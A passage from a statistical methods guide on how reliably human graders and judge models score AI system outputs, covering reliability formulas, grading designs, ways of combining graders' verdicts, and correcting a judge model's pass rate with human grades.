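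The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answers from the reliability of a single grader, *R*, without the separate variances:

reliability of the average = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

With *R* = 0.53 and four graders, this is 2.12 / 2.59 = 0.82. The formula is useful for planning a study from another study's published figure, and for checking figures that look too good. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a paper on a collection of emotional speech recordings, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for an average of raters. By the formula, reaching 0.99 would take about 33 ratings per recording. Both figures can be correct, but someone who saw only the 0.99 would badly overestimate the reliability of a single rater. A study should report the figure for the number of graders whose scores it actually uses, and preferably the single-grader figure too.

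A reliability of 0.80 is a conventional target, and whether it is enough depends on the decision. Liljequist and colleagues note that it still allows a typical error half as large as the typical difference between items. In this example, the typical error is 0.5 points, so the 95% margin on a report's average score is about one point in either direction. That is too imprecise for deciding whether a particular report deserves a 3 or a 4. Eight graders would reduce the margin to about 0.65 points.

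The formula assumes that extra graders are like the existing ones and make independent errors. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people marking objects in images and found that agreement rose steeply with the first few raters, with clearly diminishing returns beyond about six to eight. When the raters split into sizeable groups that followed different conventions, agreement fell even with more raters. A study that doubles its panel by recruiting from another profession should therefore re-estimate the variances.

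### Separating more sources of variation

Generalizability theory is the same method with more sources of variation. Which sources researchers can separate depends on what the study repeats.

Suppose each grader scores every report twice, several weeks apart. The leftover variance of 0.64 might then split into 0.40 for graders' lasting reactions to particular reports and 0.24 for chance variation between one scoring and the next. If *k* graders each score a report *m* times, the reliability of the average is

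1 / (1 + (0.25 + 0.40) / *k* + 0.24 / *km*)

| Four scores per report from | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One grader, four times | 0.58 |
| Two graders, twice each | 0.72 |
| Four graders, once each | 0.82 |

Repeating the work with the same grader reduces only the 0.24. Researchers can treat other sources of variation the same way, such as the wording of the task or luck in an AI system's attempt at it. If the system attempts each task only once, that luck counts as part of the item's quality, and adding graders will not remove it.

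A badly chosen design can also count differences between graders as differences between reports. Suppose each report has its own grader, who scores it twice. The intraclass correlation between the two scores would be (1 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 1.89 = 0.87, although the reliability of one grader is only 0.53. A report with a lenient grader would be counted as a better report. Liljequist and colleagues show that nobody can separate a grader's severity from the quality of the report in this design.

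### Ways to spend 400 gradings

Suppose a study can afford 400 gradings and wants the average quality of one system's reports. Its standard error is approximately

√(0.25 / graders + 1 / reports + 0.64 / gradings)

| Design | Reports covered | Standard error | Shows disagreement on a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, 400 reports | 400 | 0.50 | No |
| Four graders, the same 100 reports | 100 | 0.27 | Yes |
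| Four graders, 100 different reports each | 400 | 0.26 | No |
| Four graders, 100 reports graded twice and 200 once | 300 | 0.26 | Yes |

Giving each grader different reports covers the most reports, so it produces a slightly more precise average than the other designs. If the reports are assigned at random, as they were when METR split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, researchers can also compare the graders' severity. But each report gets only one score, so, as with a single grader, researchers can't separate the report's quality from leftover disagreement. They could publish a precise average without knowing whether any individual score is reliable.

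A partial overlap sample solves this with almost no loss of precision. In the last design, 100 randomly chosen reports each go to two graders, and the pairs rotate so that every grader overlaps with every other. This estimates consistency to within about 0.12 either way. Spreading the second gradings over many reports estimates consistency more precisely than having everyone grade the same few. With 75 extra gradings, the margin is about 0.14 if 75 reports each get a second grader, and about 0.18 if all four graders grade the same 25 reports.

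Severity accounts for most of the remaining error in all four designs, so the number of graders matters more than how their reports overlap. Eight graders with 50 different reports each would reduce the standard error to 0.19. But training eight people costs more than training four, and someone who grades only 50 reports has less time to get used to the rubric.

Having several people grade every item makes sense when the individual scores matter, for example because a project will act on each one, or when the disagreement is of interest. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the best number of ratings per item depended on the metric. It was 100 per conversation for a metric that compared the full spread of people's safety ratings with a model's, and one per comment for a metric that checked only the most common label on social media comments. The two datasets also differed in other ways,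 but the contrast helps explain why Riley and colleagues, who only wanted to rank systems, recommended one rating per translation while other researchers recommend more than ten per item.

### A study that put coverage first

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had language models write the user's next message in a conversation, and a judge model decided whether each message was a genuine follow-up to what the assistant had said. To check the judge, they sent packets of 100 conversations to other AI researchers, who didn't know which model had written a message or what the judge had decided. They got five completed packets back. The judge agreed with the human labels 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. They did not measure agreement between people.

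The researchers write that they did not compute agreement between annotators because they wanted to cover more packets and compare people with the judge. Coverage is a good reason to limit overlap, since we learn more about a judge's mistakes from labelling 500 different conversations once than from labelling 100 five times. But the 0.73 is hard to interpret without any measure of human agreement. The judge is about as good as another person if two researchers typically reach 0.75 with each other, but it makes far more mistakes than a person would if they typically reach 0.95.

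As a compromise, the researchers could have used the five packets to give 100 conversations to two people each and still cover 400 different ones. Confidence intervals for the judge would have been only about 12% wider, and if the human graders agreed 90% of the time, the 100 pairs would have measured that rate to within six percentage points. The researchers may already have had the data to measure agreement. The paper reports results for two packets, one of hard cases and one of typical cases, but not how the five returns were divided between them. If two people completed the same packet, the researchers could have compared their labels without any more grading.

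The missing figure matters most for the choice of judge. On the hard cases, the chosen judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with people 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the full GPT-5.4 and 67% for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. On another set of hard cases, the full model was slightly stricter, accepting 18.1% of messages as genuine to mini's 22.4%, so stricter annotators might have agreed more with the full model. The case for mini over nano is much stronger, because mini also did better on the typical cases (94% to 79%).

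### Why shell commands are easier to grade alike

Some work needs hardly any averaging across graders. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues had three instructors independently mark 1,200 answers from an exam on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a Linux computer. The correlation between instructors' marks was 0.95, and so was the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement (95% interval 0.941–0.955), so one grader is enough to exceed a target of 0.80.

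The instructors had a detailed rubric, refined over several terms, that listed accepted solutions and the deduction for each common mistake. Most answers also required little judgment, because a command usually either does what the question asked or doesn't. On average, the instructors gave 557 answers full marks and 350 a zero, about three quarters of the total. Clear cases cause little disagreement, and a mixture of zeros and full marks makes the variance between items large. Both raise reliability. A set of research reports with scores all between 2 and 4 would have neither advantage.

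The scoring may also have raised the intraclass correlation, because questions were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks. If two instructors gave every answer full marks without reading it, their marks would still vary from question to question and match perfectly, so the correlation would be 1. Dividing each mark by the maximum for its question would remove this effect.

A correlation alone can't reveal differences in severity, because adding half a mark to all of one instructor's scores leaves it unchanged. The high absolute agreement is better evidence that severity differed little here. Even so, the most lenient instructor failed 39.1% of students and the strictest 44.8%. Small differences in severity can affect the failure rate when many people score close to the pass mark.

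### How uncertain the reliability estimate is

An intraclass correlation needs a confidence interval, and for absolute agreement the interval is often surprisingly wide. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, compared seven methods in simulations. The generalized confidence interval was the only one whose 95% intervals contained the true value 94–96% of the time in every case tested. It works as follows:

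1. Calculate the three mean squares from the scores.
2. Multiply each by its degrees of freedom and divide by a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with the same degrees of freedom. This gives a plausible value for the true mean square.
3. Convert the three results into variances and an intraclass correlation.
4. Repeat this at least 100,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

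Degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons behind an estimate. With 100 reports and four graders there are 99 for the reports and 297 for leftover disagreement, but only three for severity. Extra reports show more exactly how strict these four people are, but they say nothing about how much other graders would differ. If a study of 100 shared reports estimates the standard deviation of severity at 0.5 points, the 95% intervals are:

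| Graders | Standard deviation of severity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 to 16 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.28 to 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.92 |

The upper limit for two graders is a standard deviation of 16, which is impossible on a five-point scale, so the limit is uninformative. The two graders might happen to be equally strict in a profession where opinions differ widely, or they might be its most and least lenient members.

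This uncertainty also affects absolute agreement. With four graders and 100 reports, the interval around 0.53 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, so the number of graders needed to reach 0.80 could be from 3 to 16. Consistency doesn't depend on severity, so its interval is narrower, at about 0.52 to 0.70.

Ionan, Polley and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)*, found the same pattern in simulations with 48 items, three raters and a true absolute agreement of 0.70. The average 95% interval was 0.37 wide when raters hardly differed in severity, but 0.76 wide when differences in severity caused nearly all the error. The intervals also assume normally distributed scores. With strongly skewed data, they contained the true value as little as 87% of the time, and a standard test for normality missed the skew in more than half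 of the simulated datasets. The intervals may be similarly unreliable for ratings that cluster at 4 and 5.

A report should therefore state whether the figure measures absolute agreement or consistency, whether it applies to one grader or the average of several, which statistical model produced it, and its confidence interval. Koo and Li recommend these details in a guideline summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*. A label such as "good" is not enough, because papers report the guideline's cut-offs differently. According to that review, the guideline calls values of 0.75 to 0.9 good, but the paper on Bangla speech cites the same guideline for calling everything from 0.75 upwards excellent.

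To learn about severity, it is better to recruit more graders for a small set of shared items than to give a few graders more items. Ionan and colleagues reanalysed a study in which ten emergency room staff rated the aggression of the same 24 children from videos. Absolute agreement was 0.91, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.96. The large differences between the children helped, as did having ten raters, which gave nine degrees of freedom for severity. With the variances used here, ten graders scoring 24 shared reports would narrow the interval for severity to 0.32–0.95 points with 240 gradings. With four graders, the interval was 0.28–1.9 points even after 400 gradings.

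## Combining graders' scores and reporting disagreement

The rule for combining graders' scores can change a study's conclusion. Researchers have several to choose from:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Takes the mean of the ratings | One extreme rating can move it a lot |
| Majority vote | Takes the most common verdict | Ignores the size of the majority |
| Adjudication | Settles disagreements by discussion or a further grader | Misses mistakes that the graders share |
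| Many-facet Rasch model | Estimates each grader's severity and corrects for it | Needs shared items that link the graders |
| Dawid–Skene model | Estimates each grader's error rates and weights the verdicts | Assumes that graders make independent mistakes |

### Averages, votes and adjudication

If three graders give a report 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3 and the median (the middle score) is 4. The median is better if the third grader misread the report, but the average is better if only that grader noticed that the report's main figure is false.

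A majority vote works for verdicts, but it can change what a study measures. Suppose 40% of maintainers would accept any given patch from a system. The average maintainer accepts 40% of the patches, but three maintainers voting by majority accept only 35%, and nine accept 27%. Adding voters brings the result closer to the share of patches that most maintainers would accept, which here is zero. To estimate the average maintainer's acceptance rate, researchers should calculate each grader's rate and average the rates. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, did this with five annotators who judged whether AI responses contained visible reasoning.

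Voting removes individual graders' quirks. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images. A judge model's weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with their majority label.

Adjudication takes less work than having three reviewers grade everything. If two reviewers agree on 75 of 100 patches, a third has to review only the other 25. If the third reviewer works independently, the result is the same as a majority vote of three on all 100 patches, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two match. But a patch that both reviewers wrongly accept never reaches the third. Giving the third reviewer some agreed patches mixed in with the disputed ones would show how often this happens.

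### Agreement comes before discussion

Suppose two reviewers are each right about 80% of patches and make independent mistakes. They are both right about 64% and both wrong about 4%, so they agree on 68%. They then discuss the other 32% until they agree, which raises agreement to 100%. If the reviewer who is right wins half of these discussions, the final verdicts are right for 64 + 16 = 80% of patches, no better than either reviewer alone.

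If the reviewer with the better argument wins three times in four, accuracy rises to 88%. But a reviewer may also win by being senior or stubborn. Researchers can test whether discussion helps by including patches known to be good or bad and comparing the verdicts on them before and after discussion.

Comparing each reviewer with the final verdicts is misleading too. If each reviewer wins half of the discussions, each matches the final verdict 84% of the time, partly because they helped decide it. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how AI papers build on earlier ones, avoids both mistakes. It calculates agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, from three people's independent labels for 50 papers and leaves out the adjudicated labels.

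### An adjudicator who was also an author

Activation steering changes an AI model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it writes. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score steered responses from 0 to 10 for fabrication, refusal or putting agreement before truth. To check the judges, two people independently scored 180 responses without knowing the model, the steering strength or the judges' scores. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.93 and differed by at most one point on 82% of the responses.

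The two graders' scores differed by three points or more on 17 responses. For these, an adjudicator's score replaced both graders' scores. The adjudicator was blinded in the same way as the graders but was one of the study's authors. For the remaining responses, the final score was the average of the two graders' scores.

An author knows what result the researchers hope for, and may recognise strongly steered text. But with only 17 adjudicated responses, any bias would have little effect on the average score. Even if the author had scored all of them two points above the annotators' average, the overall average would have risen by only 0.19 points. The correlation between the judges' scores and the final human scores, also 0.93, could be more affected, because the adjudicated responses were the ones people disagreed on most. Gao and colleagues could have tested this by also correlating the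 judges' scores with each annotator's scores separately.

It would have been better to use an outside adjudicator and to give them less power over the final score. Under this rule, if the annotators score a response 2 and 8 and the adjudicator scores it 7, the final score is 7, whereas the average of all three is 5.7.

### Correcting for severity

If graders differ in severity and score different items, a many-facet Rasch model can adjust for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this form:

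log(chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Difficulty is high for criteria on which good scores are rare, and the threshold measures how hard it is to move up from *k* − 1 to *k*. Suppose quality minus difficulty minus threshold is 0.5 for the step from 3 to 4. A grader of average severity (0) is then e^0.5 = 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a strict grader (severity 1), the ratio is 0.61. A 3 from the strict grader therefore suggests higher quality than a 3 from the average one.

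Software finds the values that best fit all the scores, but it needs some overlap between the sets of items that different graders score. If graders A and B score one set of reports while C and D score another, low scores in the second set could mean worse reports or stricter graders.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. T5 had the highest average score of the AI systems, but two systems trained on human feedback ranked above it after the adjustment.

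Differences in how strictly raters scored probably don't explain this change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's average about equally. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each system, which makes the estimates harder to compare between systems. They call the result a proof of concept. If an adjustment reverses a ranking, researchers should find out why before they trust the new ranking.

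Rasch models can also reveal a faulty scale, even when graders agree. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The language models agreed well on a question about violence (alpha 0.76), but the thresholds between its five possible answers were out of order. This means that at least one middle answer was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment.

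### One Dawid–Skene update

The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each grader accepts good and bad items, then gives more weight to graders who seem more accurate. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

Suppose three reviewers judge 20 patches:

| Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Patches |
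|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 8 |
| Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | 4 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 3 |
| Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 3 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 2 |

*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips with labels for boredom and other states, describes the method as a loop. Here it works like this:

1. **Guess the true verdicts.** By majority vote, the first 12 patches are ready and the other 8 are not.
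2. **Estimate the error rates.** Reviewer 1 rejected 4 of the 12 ready patches and all 8 unready ones. Reviewers 2 and 3 accepted all 12 ready patches, but each also accepted 3 of the 8 unready ones.
3. **Re-estimate the verdicts.** Take the four patches that only reviewer 1 rejected. The probability that a patch is ready and gets these three verdicts is 12/20 × 4/12 × 1 × 1 = 0.20. The probability that it is unready and gets them is 8/20 × 1 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 0.056. The chance that such a patch is ready is therefore 0.20 / 0.256 = 78%, down from the 100% assumed in step 1.
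4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3,** counting each of the four patches as 78% ready. The next three updates give 65%, 56% and 49%, so the model ends up siding with reviewer 1 against the majority.

The reason is that reviewers 2 and 3 seldom caught the same bad patches. They both rejected two, and each rejected three that the other accepted. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to have missed about 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5 other bad patches. Reviewer 1 alone rejected four patches, which is close to that estimate.

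The model needs at least three reviewers because two reviewers' verdicts provide only three independent numbers, too few to estimate the share of ready patches and each reviewer's two error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to just two classifiers, but anchored the estimates with 400 human labels.

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model's main assumptions are that graders behave the same way throughout and that their mistakes are independent given the true answer. Hard items can break the second assumption by misleading everyone at once. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model ignores item difficulty. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), includes item difficulty.

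A shared blind spot is more dangerous. In the invoicing example, two outside programmers gave identical verdicts on ten patches, and the maintainer rejected three that they both accepted. Given all three sets of verdicts, the model would estimate that the programmers make no errors and that the maintainer wrongly rejects three out of every seven ready patches. A majority vote would also wrongly count the three patches as ready, but it wouldn't label the best-informed reviewer unreliable.

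### Recomputing the result for each grader

The simplest check on any way of combining scores is to recompute the main result from each grader's scores alone. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small early study that was later replaced with a larger one. Two AI models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, each answered 20 requests for help that depended on a false claim, once with no warning and once after a message about how such misinformation works. Gemma also answered after a shorter warning, for a total of 60 replies.

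Graders who didn't know which message the model had seen scored each reply 0 if it didn't go along with the claim, 1 if it endorsed the claim and 2 if it told the user to do something harmful. Two people graded all 60 Gemma replies and disagreed on 18, for a kappa of 0.54. Only two of those disagreements were about whether the model had gone along with the claim at all (a score of 1 or 2). Kappa for that question was 0.93, and the researchers used it for their main result. This choice is sensible, but they made it after collecting the data, so readers can't be sure that the results didn't influence it.

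| Grades used | Reduction in the odds of acting on the claim | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| After adjudication | 3.97-fold | 0.008 |
| First annotator alone | 3.50-fold | 0.016 |
| Second annotator alone | 3.09-fold | 0.029 |

The message appears to work whichever annotator we trust. The differences are also small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 1.40 to 11.24.

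Oddly, the adjudicated effect is larger than either annotator's. The published ratios imply that the first annotator counted 9 of Gemma's 20 replies after the longer message as acting on the claim and the second counted 10, but the final count was 8. Adjudication must therefore have changed at least one grade on which both annotators agreed. The third grader had received ten replies chosen because the first annotator's grade differed from an automated score. Kanaan and colleagues excluded that score from their results, but it still affected which human grades the third grader checked. Choosing the replies at random would have avoided this.

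The researchers used the lower grade for disagreements that the third grader didn't see, and called this conservative. But a lower grade for a reply given after the message makes the message look more effective.

Only one person graded the 40 LLaMA replies, which are half of the 80 in the main comparison, so the recalculation changes only Gemma's grades. The grader's severity should largely cancel out of the comparison, but nobody knows how many of the LLaMA grades a second grader would have changed.

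Reporting each grader's results can also show that few graders were close to the average. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which AI model had written them. Overall, they chose the story by the newer "reasoning" model 55.2% of the time, but individual readers' rates ranged from 36.7% to 80.0%. If they had all shared the same preference, nearly all of their rates would have fallen between about 43% and 68% by chance.

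The researchers also left out one reader at a time, which moved the overall figure by only 2–4 points, so no single reader determined the average. But this test is a weak measure of how much the readers differed, because removing one of seven changes the average by only a sixth of that reader's distance from it.

Agreement can also depend on who the graders are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated premises. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, mainly because different people labelled them.

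### Mistakes and different standards

Two competent maintainers can read a patch correctly and still disagree about merging it. One may accept forty duplicated lines to fix a crash today, while the other may reject them after years of cleaning up such fixes. Adjudication can correct a mistake, but neither maintainer has made one, so it would only replace one maintainer's standard with another's.

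Written reasons help to show whether two maintainers disagree because one overlooked a problem or because they apply different standards. Anyone can test the claim "The export drops accented letters", and a reviewer who overlooked the problem will usually change the verdict once someone points it out. "This function is too long" depends on a standard, so both maintainers may keep their verdicts after hearing each other's reasons. Grading some patches twice also helps to rule out carelessness.

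A grader who disagrees with all the others may be right. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may have misunderstood the task, or the other two may have grown used to a narrow definition. Removing the new annotator's labels would raise agreement but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

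### One verdict or the whole spread

Reducing several verdicts to one can hide a large difference between systems. Suppose three maintainers each review 80 patches from system X and 80 from system Y:

| Maintainers who accept | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 |

Both systems have an average acceptance rate of 50%, and a majority accepts 40 of the 80 patches from each. But Y's patches are either clearly good or clearly bad, while whether most of X's are accepted depends on who reviews them. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues describe a "perspectivist" approach to human labels, which models differences between annotators instead of treating them as error. This approach suits questions on which reasonable people will keep disagreeing.

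A project still has to merge or reject each patch. If a study reports only the spread, readers can pick whichever rule supports their view. X has 10 mergeable patches if all three maintainers must accept, and 70 if only one must. The rule should depend on how serious a mistake would be, so a payroll project might require all three to accept, while an experimental tool might require only one.

A good study chooses in advance one rule for combining graders' scores into its main result, and reports the spread of scores alongside that result. It should also set a procedure in advance for correcting graders' factual mistakes, but keep the original verdicts and leave differences in graders' standards visible.

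### A reporting checklist

The examples below come from an imaginary study of 300 patches.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Graders and their qualifications | Two maintainers with four and seven years on the project, neither involved in the study |
| What was hidden | Author, model and automated scores. Asked afterwards, the maintainers identified the source no better than chance |
| Overlap | Both maintainers independently reviewed 100 randomly chosen patches, and each reviewed 100 others alone |
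| Full table of joint verdicts | Both accepted 70, both rejected 5, A alone accepted 15, B alone accepted 10 |
| Agreement with its interval | 75% before any discussion; Cohen's kappa 0.14 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.36) |
| Combination rule | A third maintainer, who had not seen the first two verdicts, settled the 25 disagreements. The researchers chose this rule before grading began |
| Results per grader | System X beat system Y by 12 percentage points in A's verdicts and by 7 in B's |

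If the graders are authors or colleagues of the authors, the first row should include that. The last row should repeat the study's main comparison, since two graders can have the same acceptance rate and still prefer different systems.

### Wording for a single-reviewer study

Sometimes only one qualified person is available. The study can still be useful if it describes the result as that person's verdicts:

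> One maintainer, who has worked on the project for six years, reviewed all 130 patches without knowing which system had written them, and accepted 65 (50%, 95% interval 41% to 59%). The interval accounts for the choice of patches but not the choice of reviewer. Nobody else reviewed the patches, so we could not measure agreement, and another maintainer might have accepted considerably more or fewer. The maintainer also accepted 16 of 20 known-good patches and, three weeks later, gave the same verdict as before on 18 of 20 patches. These checks do not show how often the maintainer accepts bad patches or whether another maintainer would agree.

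The title and abstract need equally careful wording. For example, "one maintainer accepted half of the patches" is accurate, but one person's verdicts can't support the claim that "half of the patches were ready to merge."

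## Calibrating automated metrics against human scores

In a large study, people might grade 100 patches while a judge model grades 1,000. Calibration means using the human grades to estimate how reliable the judge's grades are. METR's comparisons of test results with human reviews showed that test suites need calibration as much as judge models do.

### The calibration procedure

1. **Draw a random sample** from every system and every level of the automated score. A sample of high-scoring items can reveal bad work that the metric passed, but not good work that it failed.
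2. **Have several people grade the sample,** blind to the source and to the metric's score, and measure their agreement before they discuss anything.
3. **Compare their scores with the metric's,** separately for each system, looking at the average difference as well as the correlation.
4. **Correct the metric's overall result** for the average difference, and report the uncertainty that remains.
5. **Repeat this** when the systems, the judge or its prompt change.

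If only the judge changes, researchers can test the new judge on items that people have already graded, provided nobody used those items to tune its prompt. A new AI system needs new human grades, because it may make mistakes that the judge has not been tested on.

When people grade a sample chosen by score level, the estimate for the full set has to weight each level by its share of that set. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 patches, and people grade 50 that it passed and 50 that it failed. They accept 34 of the passed patches and 4 of the failed ones, or 38 of 100. Passed patches make up 60% of the full set but only half of the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 8% = 44%, not 38%.

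### How human noise limits the correlation

Even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with noisy human scores. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × metric reliability)

On the business school benchmark described earlier, the judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the graders'. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.6 and the judge had no noise of its own, the true correlation would be 0.54 / √0.6, or about 0.70. The answer depends heavily on the reliability:

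| Human reliability | Highest possible correlation | True correlation if the observed one is 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

So the same 0.54 could come from a nearly perfect judge and very noisy graders, or from a mediocre judge and perfect graders.

The formula assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated to the judge's errors and to the quality of the work. If the graders and the judge both overrate fluent prose, their shared error raises the observed correlation, and the corrected correlation makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The "true" correlation therefore measures how well the judge's scores track the average score that many such graders would give, which may differ from the quality of the work.

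The reliability must also be that of the scores used, such as the average of three graders' scores. The formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but 0.54 is a rank correlation, so 0.70 is only approximate.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. The earlier, optimistic 95% interval for the correlation of 0.54 ran from 0.22 to 0.75. Dividing by √0.6 widens it to 0.28 to 0.97, even if the reliability is exactly 0.6.

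A judge model may also give the same report different scores on different runs. If its reliability were 0.9, the true correlation would be about 0.73, but that figure applies to the judge's scores averaged over many runs. Anyone who plans to run the judge only once per report should not correct for its noise, because the same noise will affect its scores in use.

Reducing noise in the human scores is better than correcting for it. Averaging three graders with a reliability of 0.6 each gives a reliability of 0.82, which raises the highest possible correlation with the human scores from 0.77 to 0.90. An automated judge with a true correlation of 0.70 would then have an observed correlation of 0.63 instead of 0.54, and the estimate would depend less on the correction.

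### A judge checked against one reviewer

With only one human grader, nobody can estimate how reliable the human grading is, so the limit is unknown. *DYNAMICDX* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models diagnose neurological patients from videos. In each of 71 consultations, a model watched a clip, asked about the patient's history, ordered tests and named a diagnosis. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded the diagnosis as accurate, partial or not accurate, using a list of acceptable answers that clinical experts had written for each case.

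To check the judge, one independent reviewer graded all 71 diagnoses by GPT-5.6-luna with the same rubric:

| | Reviewer: accurate | Reviewer: partial | Reviewer: not accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: accurate** | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| **Judge: partial** | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| **Judge: not accurate** | 0 | 2 | 23 |

The judge and the reviewer agreed on 65 of 71 diagnoses (91.5%) and never differed by more than one grade. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.947. This is also the Pearson correlation between their grades, because the judge gave each grade as many times as the reviewer did.

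This is a strong result, but it has at least two possible explanations. The reviewer might be perfectly reliable, in which case all six disagreements are the judge's errors. Or the judge might be perfect and the reviewer's reliability only 0.947² = 0.90, in which case a second reviewer would agree with the first less often than the judge does. The two explanations differ fairly little at this level of agreement, but if the observed correlation had been 0.54, the reviewer's reliability could have been anywhere from 0.29 to 1.

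Both explanations assume that the judge and the reviewer made independent mistakes. But they used the same lists of acceptable answers, so if a list wrongly excluded a diagnosis, both would probably have marked it wrong.

The lists probably made this an easy task to agree on. Li and colleagues used two people for other parts of the work, and those people agreed less well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for which test results had been decisive and 0.83 for the visible sign in each video. These were different tasks, so the kappas don't show how well two reviewers would agree on the 71 short answers. Li and colleagues could have measured that by having a second reviewer grade the same answers.

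### Correcting the judge's pass rate

An automated judge with a known bias can still be useful. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines many automated scores with a few human ones. It estimates the judge's average error on items that people have graded, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on the rest.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 patches. On 100 other patches chosen at random from the same source, the judge passes 62 and people pass 45. The judge passes 20 patches that people fail and fails 3 that people pass, so it passes 17 too many overall.

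corrected rate = 60% − (62% − 45%) = 43%

There are two sources of uncertainty:

- **The judge's rate.** Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.00024.
- **The correction.** Each patch contributes +1 if only the judge passes it, −1 if only people do, and 0 otherwise. The average square is 0.23 and the average is 0.17, so the variance is (0.23 − 0.17²) / 100 = 0.00201.

The standard error is √(0.00024 + 0.00201) = 0.047. The 100 human grades alone would have given 45% with a standard error of 0.050, so adding a thousand automated verdicts improved the precision about as much as ten more human grades would have.

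Now suppose people had passed 59 of the 100 patches and disagreed with the judge on only 7, of which the judge passed 5 and people passed 2. The corrected rate is then 57%, and its standard error falls to 0.031. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 260 human grades.

The judge in the first example is more useful with less weight. At half weight, the estimate is the human rate plus half the difference between the judge's two rates, or 45% + ½ × (60% − 62%) = 44%. The standard error falls from 0.047 to 0.041 because the estimate contains less of the judge's noise. Later versions of the method choose the weight from the data. Estimating the human pass rate separately for patches the judge passed and patches it failed, as in the sampling example, has nearly the same effect.

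### When a judge saves human effort

The table shows what 1,000 automated verdicts add to 100 human grades, assuming that half the patches pass, the judge errs equally often in both directions, and its verdicts get full weight.

| Patches on which judge and people disagree | Standard error | Human grades needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.052 | 91 |
| 15% | 0.042 | 143 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 200 |
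| 5% | 0.027 | 333 |
| 2% | 0.021 | 556 |

At 25% disagreement, using the judge is slightly worse than ignoring it. At 10%, it halves the human work.

The judge has to be more accurate when passes are rare. If people pass only 10% of patches, the judge helps only if the correction's variance per patch is below 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If its mistakes are split evenly between false passes and false rejections, they must therefore affect fewer than 9% of patches. A judge that rejected every patch would agree with people 90% of the time but would not reduce the amount of human grading needed.

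A judge therefore saves human effort when it disagrees with people much less often than guessing would, there are many more items than people can grade, and the human-graded items are a random sample of the full set. If people graded patches from an older model, or only patches that looked suspicious, the correction may not apply to the rest.

The corrected rate also inherits the graders' severity and any bias they share, and more automated verdicts can't reduce either.

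### The alternative annotator test

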